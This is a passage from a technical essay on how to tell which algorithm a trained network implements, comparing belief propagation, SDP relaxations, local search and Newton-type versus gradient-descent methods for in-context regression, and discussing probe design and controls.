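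Whether the algorithms' scores differ depends on the graphs. On a collection of graphs from Reddit, the greedy algorithm, the sampling method and LwD all found sets averaging 350.73 vertices. On random graphs with 3,000 vertices, each with 100 neighbors, the greedy algorithm's sets averaged about 184 vertices, the sampling method's about 200 and LwD's about 191.

Wu and colleagues also tested one of the theoretical barriers. Researchers have conjectured that no efficient algorithm finds independent sets much larger than $n \ln d/d$ in large random graphs, where $n$ is the number of vertices and $d$ the average number of neighbors. The classical solver KaMIS found sets at least 1.2 times this size on graphs with up to a million vertices. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a theorem in the paper that proposed it assumes $d$ above $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. But it means that exceeding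 such a barrier on graphs of ordinary size doesn't show that a network belongs to a different class of algorithms.

### Networks that follow an algorithm only on familiar inputs

Someone who believes that a network implements BP could object that none of these tests is fair, because the network was trained on one kind of input. It may run BP on that kind of input and do something else on a 924-vertex graph of overlapping choices. Divergence from BP on such a graph would then refute only the claim that the network runs BP on every input.

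The point at which a network fails on very large formulas may reflect their unfamiliar size as much as the algorithm it runs. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, solvers trained on formulas of up to 256 variables did clearly worse on formulas of 1,024, while classical algorithms stayed stable. But size doesn't always matter so much. NeuroSAT trained on formulas of at most 40 variables and still solved every formula with up to 2,000 variables at 3.8 clauses per variable.

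The objection applies only when the network fails to match BP. If the network makes BP's distinctive mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, that is still good evidence for BP over any rival that doesn't make them, because training never rewarded those answers. An example is the transformer that kept matching the accuracy of BP run with outdated assumptions.

To test the narrower claim, the experimenter can filter fresh samples from the training distribution for inputs on which the candidates disagree. Small formulas may produce more disagreements than large ones. Survey propagation, for instance, is among the best solvers on very large random formulas, but on formulas of up to 256 variables, short loops often prevent it from converging. If a NeuroSAT network solves many of the small formulas on which survey propagation fails, it isn't running survey propagation on familiar inputs either.

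If filtering finds too few instances on which the candidates disagree, one can create them by changing a familiar instance step by step, for example by strengthening the couplings around a loop. Suppose the network agrees with both BP and the exact answer while the two coincide, and stays with the exact answer as they separate. Its disagreement with BP is then hard to attribute to unfamiliar input, because the change in the input was small and the network still gave correct answers. If the network instead becomes erratic before the candidates separate, the input has moved outside the range in which the network works, and the result is not evidence against either candidate.

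The claim also has to state its range in advance, or its defenders could shrink the range after every failure.

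## How answers change as iterations are added

Most of the candidate algorithms are iterative, so they produce an answer after every step. A recurrent network produces one after every round, and an ordinary deep network produces one after every layer if the experimenter adds a readout there. Comparing these sequences of answers is more informative than comparing only the final answers, because the earlier answers are usually wrong in ways that depend on the algorithm.

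### What each candidate does at each step

If belief propagation (BP) runs on a tree with all messages starting at zero, its belief about a variable after $k$ rounds is the exact probability computed from only the part of the tree within $k$ edges of that variable. Once $k$ reaches the tree's diameter, that part is the whole tree, and further rounds change nothing.

On a graph with a loop, extra rounds can make BP less accurate. In the triangle used earlier, where only the first variable has evidence, BP's belief about that variable is exactly right, at 0.75, for two rounds. In the third round, the evidence returns to the first variable and the belief rises to 0.794, then approaches 0.798 in later rounds. If a network gave the right answer for two rounds and then made this particular mistake in the third, the pattern would be hard to explain unless the network was running BP or a closely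 related algorithm.

BP may also never settle. Take Max-Cut on four vertices that are all joined to each other, with $\tanh\beta = 0.8$, and start every message with a hyperbolic tangent of $u = 0.1$. Each message combines the two others that reach its sender, so every round replaces $u$ by

$$-0.8\cdot\frac{2u}{1+u^2}$$

The sign of $u$ changes with each iteration, and its size grows until $u$ alternates between about 0.775 and −0.775. Every vertex's belief then alternates between 0.998 and 0.002, although the exact probability is ½. Rounding the beliefs puts all four vertices in one group, then all four in the other, and cuts no edges either time.

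Gradient ascent on the semidefinite (SDP) relaxation is much smoother. For a graph with a single edge whose two vectors start at right angles, the update given earlier, with a step size of 0.5, raises the relaxed objective from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.988, 0.9986 and 0.9998. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. On larger graphs the gains are less regular, but the objective still doesn't fall if the step size is small enough.

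WalkSAT flips one variable per step, so consecutive assignments differ only in that variable. A flip can increase or decrease the number of unsatisfied clauses.

The speed at which information spreads can't distinguish between the message-passing candidates, because each round carries information across one edge, whatever the weights. In a chain of eleven vertices with evidence only at one end, the value at the other end can't respond before round ten, whether the network runs BP, gradient ascent on an SDP or no particular algorithm. So if a network becomes correct on trees after about as many rounds as the diameter, that is poor evidence for BP, because no message-passing procedure could in general be correct sooner.

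### Transformers that do linear regression

The best-developed comparison of this kind is for linear regression, an easier problem than SAT. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ of 20 random numbers with an output $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. Each prompt contains up to 40 examples and uses new hidden weights $w$. The network has to predict each output from its input and the preceding examples.

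The standard solution is least squares. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the outputs in a vector $y$, and $S = X^\top X$, it amounts to solving $Sw = X^\top y$. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the estimate against the current error:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y)$$

Iterative Newton's method instead improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$ and uses it to compute the weights:

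$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k,\qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Newton's method needs only about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Gradient descent adds roughly the same number of correct digits at each step, while Newton's method eventually doubles the total number of correct digits at each step.

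If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its answer after $k$ iterations is exactly the answer that gradient descent from zero reaches after $2^k$ steps, so ten Newton iterations equal 1,024 gradient steps. To see this, let $R_k = I - SM_k$ be the error remaining in the inversion after $k$ Newton iterations. Substituting the Newton update gives $R_{k+1} = R_k^2$, so $R_k = (I-\eta S)^{2^k}$. Gradient descent multiplies its remaining error by $I - \eta S$ at each step, so its error after $m$ steps is $(I-\eta S)^m$, which equals $R_k$ when $m = 2^k$.

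With that starting point, gradient descent also produces every answer that Newton's method produces, but after a different number of steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$, which makes the correspondence inexact, but the number of gradient steps needed still grows exponentially with the number of Newton iterations.

To get an answer from every layer, the researchers froze the trained network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's hidden states. They listed the network's errors on the successive examples of a prompt, did the same for an algorithm, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. For each layer, they looked for the number of algorithm steps that gave the highest average similarity.

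| Layer | Best-matching Newton iteration | Similarity | Best-matching gradient step | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 50 | 0.831 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 50 | 0.946 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | 200–250 | 0.974 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 0.988 | 400–1,000 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 | 1,250 | 0.987 |

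Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rises by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grows much faster, but the early figures are coarse because the comparison covers only the first step and then every fiftieth. The last layers add little because the network has practically reached the least-squares solution.

The bottom row shows why the intermediate answers matter. At the last layer, the best similarity is 0.994 for both Newton's method and conjugate gradient, and 0.987 for gradient descent. Conjugate gradient is faster than gradient descent but also uses only gradients. Comparing only final predictions would barely distinguish the three methods. From layer 4 to layer 8, the matching number of conjugate gradient steps roughly doubles with each layer (about 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30), while the number of Newton steps rises by a constant amount.

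High similarity between errors means little by itself here. The network hasn't started to solve the problem at layer 1, yet its errors already have a similarity of 0.920 with those of Newton's first iteration and 0.954 with those of the first gradient step. When Fu and colleagues fitted a weight vector to that layer's predictions, its similarity with Newton's first estimate was zero. The errors are probably similar because predictions close to zero have errors close to $-y_i$, as do the predictions of any algorithm that has barely begun. Fitted weight vectors show the same linear trend from layer 3 on, so the main finding doesn't depend on this flaw in the measure.

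In the same experiment with a 10-layer LSTM, however, the answers didn't improve from layer to layer, and a readout on the first layer predicted as well as the whole network. The LSTM's average error was close to that of Newton's method after five iterations, but the LSTM was better on recent examples than on early ones, while five Newton iterations do equally well on both. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which uses one example at a time.

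### Data that slow gradient descent down

Both algorithms converge quickly on easy data, so a difference in their speed is harder to measure. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others. Half of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix were 100 and half were 1. The directions were random for each prompt, so the network could not learn one fixed rescaling that would make all the prompts easy.

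Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still converged within 12 layers, and its last layer still matched Newton's method after about 21 iterations. This is good evidence that the transformer does not perform one gradient step per layer, or even ten. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, since any procedure that corrects for the uneven directions would produce a similar result.

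Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run $k$ iterations of Newton's method in $k + 8$ layers: three to set up, one per iteration, and five to read out the prediction. With 12 layers, this construction can run only four iterations, but the trained network gets as far as about 21, so it can't be running this construction. The construction also uses a simplified form of attention for the Newton steps. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a different construction, which likewise concerns what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights.

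Network size doesn't identify the algorithm either. The transformer matched least squares with hidden vectors of 32 or 64 numbers and failed with shorter ones, but any method that has to store an estimate of 20 weights would need room for it.

### The dispute over gradient descent

These results challenged the dominant view at the time. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had argued that each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. They worked mainly with linear transformers, which lack the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weight attention. The same paper introduced GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also changes the inputs as it runs, and reported that trained linear transformers converge to it.

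Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method", meaning one that uses curvature as well as gradients. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also matches the transformer's layers at a steady pace, so they don't conclude that the transformer runs Newton's method specifically.

Even this narrower claim turned out to leave room for a kind of gradient descent. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, analyzed GD++, with von Oswald as one of the authors. Each layer of GD++ makes two updates:

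$$x_i \leftarrow (I + \omega\,\Sigma)\,x_i,\qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \omega'\,\langle\alpha, x_i\rangle$$

Here $\Sigma = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$ and $\alpha = \sum_j y_j x_j$ are computed from the layer's current inputs and outputs, and $\omega$ and $\omega'$ are numbers learned for that layer. The first update reshapes the data so that later gradient steps work better, and the second is a gradient step.

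For example, suppose $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. The first update turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1+\omega\lambda)^2$. With $\omega = -0.005$, the eigenvalues become 25 and 0.99. Two more layers, with $\omega = -0.02$ and $\omega = -0.08$, bring them to 6.25 and 0.95, then to 1.56 and 0.81. After three layers, the condition number has fallen from 100 to less than 2, and a single gradient step can remove most of the remaining error.

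Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameter values, GD++ needs $O(\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon))$ layers, the same rate as Newton's method. They offer this as a plausible explanation of the steady pace that Fu and colleagues had found. The theorem doesn't establish that explanation, because it concerns linear transformers and the experiment used a softmax network. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their claim, arguing that GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse of $S$.

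Part of this disagreement is about what to call GD++, which takes a gradient descent step at each layer but converges as fast as a second-order method. But GD++ and Newton's method have different intermediate states. In the construction for Newton's method, each example keeps its original input $x_i$ next to the product $M_k x_i$. In GD++, each example has a transformed input and the part of $y_i$ that the network hasn't yet fit. Both methods converge at the same rate, so the rate can't show which of these a trained network stores.

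A rate therefore identifies a family of algorithms:

| Method | Steps needed for error $\varepsilon$ | Match with successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Grows exponentially |
| Conjugate gradient | $\sqrt{\kappa}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Roughly doubles per layer |
| BFGS | Faster than any fixed factor per step | Grows steadily |
| Iterative Newton | $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | About three more per layer |
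| GD++ | $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Not compared |

Knowing the algorithm's family is still useful because it rules out plain gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per layer, which had been a serious candidate.

In their most general result, Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of every linear transformer maintains the weights of a linear model, and that under some restrictions its update resembles gradient descent with momentum. This is a generic reading in the sense used earlier. It would also hold for random weights, so it is less informative about training than their experiments with noisy data. When the amount of noise varied between prompts, trained networks beat GD++ by learning an additional step that shrinks the outputs according to their overall size. GD++ behaved as though every prompt had the same amount of noise.

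### Language models and the order of examples

This may not apply to large language models. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi argued in 2023 that real language models don't learn from their prompts by gradient descent. One of their objections is that a model's answer can change when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Gradient descent on the whole set adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference.

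This objection counts equally against Newton's method, GD++ and exact least squares, because they use the examples only through sums such as $S$ and $X^\top y$. It doesn't exclude online gradient descent, which depends on the order of the examples. It also doesn't refute the findings on linear regression, because those networks were trained on a single narrow task and may well work differently from a network that learned from ordinary text.

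### Later work on the same question

The gradient descent reading has continued in new settings. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers to classify points from labeled examples in the prompt. They compared the trained networks with a single step of gradient descent on loss, confidence and the sensitivity of predictions to small changes in the query. For softmax attention, the matching step uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and starts from zero. Its scores for the classes are

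$$c\,\sum_i \mathbf{y}_i\,\frac{e^{a\,x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}}}{\sum_j e^{a\,x_j\cdot x_{\text{query}}}}$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ marks the class of example $i$, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. One could equally describe this formula as a vote in which examples closer to the query count for more. The two descriptions give identical answers on every input, so even a perfect match couldn't favor one over the other. With several layers they would make different predictions, because gradient descent would correct the errors left by the first step and a repeated vote would not. With one layer there is no convergence rate to measure.

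In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices and extracted the update rule algebraically from the trained weights. The same rule appeared in three settings, and they proved that it converges at a second-order rate on full batches of data. This is stronger evidence than that of Fu and colleagues, who had to infer the kind of algorithm from the convergence rate.

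Other work questions whether trained networks iterate at all. With only one input variable, the least-squares slope is one sum divided by another. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the slope directly, using layer normalization to do the division. It describes the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent as "still unclear", but at least one of its own training runs may not use the constructed division. A few months later, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarized most earlier work as finding gradient descent, which in effect carries out the division by repeated multiplication and addition. Reading out a prediction at every layer could help distinguish the two methods, because direct division should make the error drop at one layer instead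 of gradually.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, show how much the choice of data matters. They study a simplified one-layer transformer that writes down its current estimate of the weights after each step and reads it again for the next. In the first phase of training, it learns to imitate gradient descent. In the second, the training target is simply the true weights. They prove that the network then comes close to the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a momentum term to gradient descent:

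$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\,(S w_t - X^\top y) + \beta_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Earlier work on this task used so many examples that $S$, after scaling, was close to the identity matrix. The error then shrinks equally fast in every direction, and gradient descent and Heavy-Ball converge at the same rate. To distinguish the two methods, Cai and Cao let the number of examples grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With ten examples per dimension in a large problem, the condition number is about 3.7. At their best fixed settings, gradient descent then multiplies the error by about 0.57 per step and Heavy-Ball by about 0.32. After five steps, roughly 6% of the error remains with gradient descent and 0.3% with Heavy-Ball.

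Heavy-Ball uses only gradients, so a network that is faster than gradient descent need not be using a second-order method. The same architecture also ends up with a different algorithm after each of the two phases, which is another reason to tie any claim to one set of trained weights.

### Longer runs of recurrent SAT networks

Another way to test NeuroSAT and its relatives is to run them for more rounds. Mojžíšek and colleagues did this with a simplified relative that has one node per variable instead of one per literal. During training, a MaxSAT solver found whichever of the best assignments was closest to the network's current prediction, and the network learned to move toward it. The training formulas came from NeuroSAT's generator and had at most 40 variables.

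A random assignment violates about 21 of the 228 clauses in a typical 40-variable test formula, and about 51 of the 547 in a typical 100-variable one. As the network runs, the number of violated clauses falls steeply in the first few rounds and then slowly. On all the test sets, going from 25 to 125 rounds reduced the number of violated clauses and increased the share of formulas solved.

Mojžíšek and colleagues take this curve as evidence that the network carries out a continuous optimization much like an SDP relaxation. The shape fits that explanation, but it also fits other methods. Local search usually makes fast progress at first too, because a random assignment offers many flips that repair clauses. Averaging can also hide sudden changes, since the average would still be smooth if each run improved in one jump but at a different round for each formula. The original NeuroSAT's votes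 swing suddenly in individual runs, so the curve for a single formula is better evidence than the average. Individual runs of the newer network mostly improve steadily, but some fluctuate, particularly on unsatisfiable formulas, so a later round can be worse than an earlier one. Gradient ascent with small steps wouldn't lower its own objective in this way, but the number of violated clauses after rounding could still rise.

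The number of rounds needed to find a solution is more specific. The following figures are for satisfiable formulas. Each run stopped at the first solution or after 100 rounds, and the medians cover only the formulas that the network solved.

| Variables | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on up to 40 variables: solved | 79.0% | 48.3% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Median rounds | 13 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
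| Trained on up to 100 variables: solved | 81.2% | 58.7% | 68.2% | 36.5% |
| Median rounds | 12 | 18 | 20 | 26 |

These numbers rule out WalkSAT at one flip per round. A random assignment to 400 variables differs from any given solution on about 200 of them, so 26 flips would almost never be enough. The network would have to make about eight useful flips per round. It could still be running a parallel local search or another algorithm that updates all the variables together. The number of variables NeuroSAT flips per round and the rise of the SDP objective during its runs allow a closer comparison.

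Restarts also help. On 40-variable formulas, the network correctly decided satisfiability 84% of the time with one random start and 93% with five. The paper gives the 84% as the result after 125 rounds in one place and after 25 in another, so part of the gain may come from the extra rounds. Half of the test formulas are unsatisfiable, and the network gets all of these right because it classifies a formula as unsatisfiable whenever it finds no solution. It therefore solved about 68% of the satisfiable formulas with one start and 86% with five.

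If every satisfiable formula had the same 68% chance of success on each start, the network would solve 99.7% of them within five starts. The actual figure is much lower, so some formulas must be persistently hard for this network, as they were for the simplified NeuroSAT tested earlier.

Runs from different starting points sometimes reach different solutions, and some get stuck. Mojžíšek and colleagues infer that the network's implicit objective is non-convex and, unlike an SDP, has local optima. This may be right, but a convex relaxation could produce both results. It can have several optimal solutions, as on the 924-vertex graph, and each satisfying assignment of a formula can be one of them. A solver can also reach the relaxation's optimum and still get a bad assignment from rounding, which would look like getting stuck. Telling these cases apart requires the value of the relaxed objective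 at the end of each run as well as the number of violated clauses.

A variant of the network tests more directly whether the assignment is all the network carries from round to round. It runs for some rounds, reads out an assignment, adds noise to it, turns it back into vectors and continues. On 100-variable formulas, with 300 rounds in total, 15 cycles of 20 rounds gave 68.7% correct decisions and six cycles of 50 rounds gave 76.2%. A single cycle of 50 rounds gave 73.0%, more than the 15 short cycles gave with six times as many rounds.

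Restarting WalkSAT from its current assignment would lose nothing, because the assignment is its whole state. This network seems to lose something useful at each restart, which suggests that its vectors contain more than one bit per variable. The added noise makes the result less clear, since it would set WalkSAT back too. Running the same schedule without noise would show how much of the loss comes from discarding the vectors.

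## Reading belief propagation from hidden states

A network that runs belief propagation (BP) must store BP's messages in its hidden states. An experimenter can look for them with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the states contain enough information to compute that quantity. But the hidden states of any good solver contain enough information to compute many quantities, so a high score means little until we know which other networks would also produce it.

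### Choosing what to predict

The final belief about each variable is a poor target for a probe, because BP, enumeration and variable elimination all end with the same beliefs on trees. A probe for beliefs should therefore succeed on any network that gets the right answers. Messages are more distinctive. The message from variable $i$ to its neighbor $j$ leaves out what $j$ sent to $i$, so $i$ needs a separate sum for every neighbor.

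Even so, a message probe can succeed on a network that stores only beliefs. The belief about $i$ depends on the sum of all its incoming messages, and the sum for $j$ leaves out just one of them. If $i$ has $d$ neighbors whose messages vary independently and by the same amount, the two sums have a correlation of $\sqrt{(d-1)/d}$. In NeuroSAT's 40-variable training formulas, a variable occurs about 25 times, which gives 0.98. It is better to predict the difference between the sums that $i$ uses for two neighbors $j$ and $k$:

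$$\Big(\theta_i + \sum_{t\neq j}\nu^{t\to i}\Big) - \Big(\theta_i + \sum_{t\neq k}\nu^{t\to i}\Big) = \nu^{k\to i} - \nu^{j\to i}$$

Everything the two sums share cancels, and a single total per variable doesn't determine what is left.

The round also matters, because early messages are better probe targets than final ones. Once the messages on an edge have settled, the beliefs at its two ends and the coupling between them determine both messages. In the earlier two-variable example, the beliefs are 0.881 and 0.324 and the coupling is −0.5. The only settled messages that fit have hyperbolic tangents of −0.352 in one direction and zero in the other. A flexible probe could compute these messages even if the network got its beliefs by enumeration. Before the messages settle, they still depend on values from the previous round, so the probe can't compute them from the beliefs and coupling alone.

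The experimenter should train the probe to predict BP's error, which is the difference between BP's belief and the true probability. For the first variable in the three-variable loop, BP's belief is 0.798 and the true probability is 0.750, so the error is 0.048. A network that computes exact probabilities doesn't need to compute this error. BP's beliefs themselves are again too easy to predict. Suppose the true probabilities in a test set have a standard deviation of 0.25, and BP's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are unrelated to them. A probe that reads the true probabilities perfectly then explains 96% of the variation in BP's beliefs.

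Probing only the last hidden states can point to the wrong algorithm, even when the match is excellent. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a linear map recovers exact Bayesian beliefs from a transformer's hidden vectors. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked one step earlier. Their data came from a chain with three hidden states, each of which favors one of three symbols. The forward algorithm, which is BP along a chain, updates its belief by multiplying in the evidence from each new symbol. The final states of a one-layer transformer matched those beliefs. The states after attention, before the feed-forward layer, followed a different formula:

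$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Each symbol $z_s$ changes the belief about the current state $S_d$ by an amount that does not depend on the other symbols. If states persist with probability 0.7 and emit their favored symbol with probability 0.6, a long run of one symbol brings the exact belief to 0.82, while adding these corrections gives 0.93. The feed-forward layer then converts the sums into nearly exact beliefs.

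The formula also gave a testable prediction. In some chains, a symbol's influence alternates between positive and negative as the symbol gets older. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough for these chains. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head did worse on them, and that adding a second head fixed the problem. The formula matched the states closely when each hidden state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. Still, this transformer reaches the forward algorithm's answers by adding first and correcting afterwards. A probe on the final states would not have shown this.

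### Controls for a probe

The simplest control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. A GNN with random weights already mixes information from neighboring nodes, so its vectors reflect how many neighbors a variable has and what fields are nearby, and BP's first few messages depend on little else. The untrained copy's score shows how much of the trained network's score comes from the input and the architecture.

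Networks trained on related data provide a stricter comparison. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text shaped by a hidden variable with eight states, then used a linear probe to predict an ideal observer's beliefs about that variable. A probe on a control model fit those beliefs poorly but still guessed the current state more often than chance. Guessing the state correctly is therefore much weaker evidence than reproducing the observer's probabilities.

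A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read parts of speech from a language model. They gave each distinct word a random tag, kept it the same at every occurrence, and trained the probe to predict these tags instead of the real ones. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorize which tag goes with each word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

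| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. Dropout, a common way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help.

Random formulas have no vocabulary of recurring words, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes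 beat it. For BP, the experimenter could shuffle messages among edges in the same round whose variables have the same number of positive occurrences and the same number of negative ones. A probe that only counts occurrences would score the same on the shuffled messages.

Selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The random-tag method attributes any success on the control task to the probe, but every probe can memorize more easily when word identity is easy to read from the hidden state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model and found that it got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It therefore seemed the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity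 as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity would still not show which algorithm the network implements, since a probe for exact probabilities and a probe for BP's beliefs could both be highly selective.

The transformer that Piotrowski and colleagues studied shows most clearly why probes should be small. Its feed-forward layer turns sums of corrections into exact beliefs. A probe with a hidden layer could do the same, and would then decode exact beliefs from activations before the network had computed them. For BP on a graph, the probe should receive only the vectors at the two ends of an edge, because a probe with access to the whole graph could run BP itself.

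Linear probes can also mislead. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) points out that the probability of any future event is a linear function of the belief over hidden states. A linear probe can therefore recover that probability from any network that stores the belief in linear form, even if the network has never made that prediction.

The test graphs should be new to the probe, and preferably of a different kind. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) did this with 45 small models and found almost the same alignment of hidden states in contexts held out from training as in the others. For BP, an especially useful test is to train the probe on trees, where BP's beliefs equal the true probabilities, and then apply it unchanged to graphs with loops. Nothing in that training favors BP's 0.798 over the exact 0.750, so if the probe's readings on the loopy graphs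 match BP's errors, those errors very likely come from the network.

The same probe should also be tested on the quantities that rival algorithms compute: exact probabilities, naive mean-field values, inner products of SDP vectors, and simple counts of positive and negative occurrences. If the probe predicts BP's messages no better than these, its results favor none of the algorithms. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) compares a network that has BP's message rules built in with an ordinary graph attention network trained to predict probabilities directly. Running the probe on such a pair would show whether it can distinguish a network built around BP from one that only gets similar answers.

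None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe reads. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) read a language model's beliefs about a user's preferences and found that the accuracy of those beliefs didn't significantly predict how far the model's choices departed from the Bayesian ones. The paper rightly warns that this doesn't mean the beliefs are irrelevant. Swapping hidden states between runs tests more directly whether the network uses them.

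### Probing for a parsing algorithm

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) applied most of these controls to the Inside-Outside algorithm, a close relative of BP. The algorithm computes the probability that a span of words forms a phrase. It multiplies an inside probability, based on the words in the span, by an outside probability, based on the rest of the sentence. These correspond to BP's upward and downward messages when the shape of the tree is unknown.

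Zhao and colleagues generated sentences from a probabilistic grammar fitted to English and trained transformers to fill in hidden words. The sentences had grammatical structure but no meaning that could reveal it. A probe took the vectors of a span's first and last words and predicted the span's probability, rescaled within each sentence. The figures below are correlations between the probe's predictions and the algorithm's values.

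| Network and probe | Spans of 2 words | Spans of 5 words | Spans of 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 12 layers, 16-unit probe | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1 layer, linear probe | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 layer, 16-unit probe | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The probes did much worse on the vectors that enter the first layer. After training on artificial sentences, they did only slightly worse when tested on real English ones. On a related task, predicting relative depth in the parse tree, the linear probe was the more selective. At the ninth layer, it predicted 80.1% of the real labels correctly and 59.5% of the random ones.

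Zhao and colleagues suggest that training may push the network to approximate the Inside-Outside algorithm, but their results with a one-layer network count against this. Their construction of the algorithm needs about two layers per word, or roughly 50 for an average sentence, yet for spans of ten words the probe reaches a correlation of 0.68 with one layer, compared with 0.77 with twelve. Most of what the probe recovers therefore requires far less than the full recursion. The probe's target is also the product of the inside and outside probabilities, and probing for each separately would have tested the algorithm's intermediate steps.

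### Transformers trained on sequences from a tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the shape of the tree. A root symbol produces two children, each child produces two more, and after four levels the result is a row of 16 symbols. Each symbol is one of four, and every pair of children has exactly one possible parent. Anyone who knows the rules and sees all 16 symbols can therefore work back to the root with certainty.

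Their filtering parameter $k$ controls how much of this structure the data contain. With $k = 0$ the whole tree is intact. With a larger $k$, the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$ are drawn independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full tree, and only the branching below that level remains. The strong correlations then extend over blocks of $2^{4-k}$ symbols, so with $k = 4$ the 16 symbols are independent given the root. Each value of $k$ has its own exact BP algorithm.

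Besides filling in a hidden symbol, the networks learned to name the root. The test with outdated assumptions, described earlier, used networks trained on the full tree and tested on filtered data. For root prediction, Garnier-Brun and colleagues also tried the reverse, testing networks trained on filtered data on the full tree. Perfect accuracy is possible on full-tree data, but these networks reached only the accuracy of BP with the matching filter. Like that version of BP, they did not use long-range correlations that would have helped.

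The networks' full probabilities were also close to BP's, even though the networks were trained only on the correct symbols, not on probabilities. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, the match was looser but the correlation was still high. These sequences are very unlikely under the full tree but still possible, so exact BP handles them like any others. The looser match suggests that the networks use an approximation fitted to typical data.

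Attention maps show structure in the hidden computation that outputs can't. They record how much each position draws on every other, averaged over 10,000 sequences. When the symbols were independent given the root, the maps were nearly uniform. As the filter decreased, blocks appeared that matched the size of the correlated blocks in the data. For the full tree, early layers mostly connected neighboring symbols and later layers connected larger groups, which is the order in which BP moves up the tree. This is good evidence that the network combines information level by level. But the maps don't show which quantities the network computes, since a method that moves up the same tree with different quantities would draw on the same positions.

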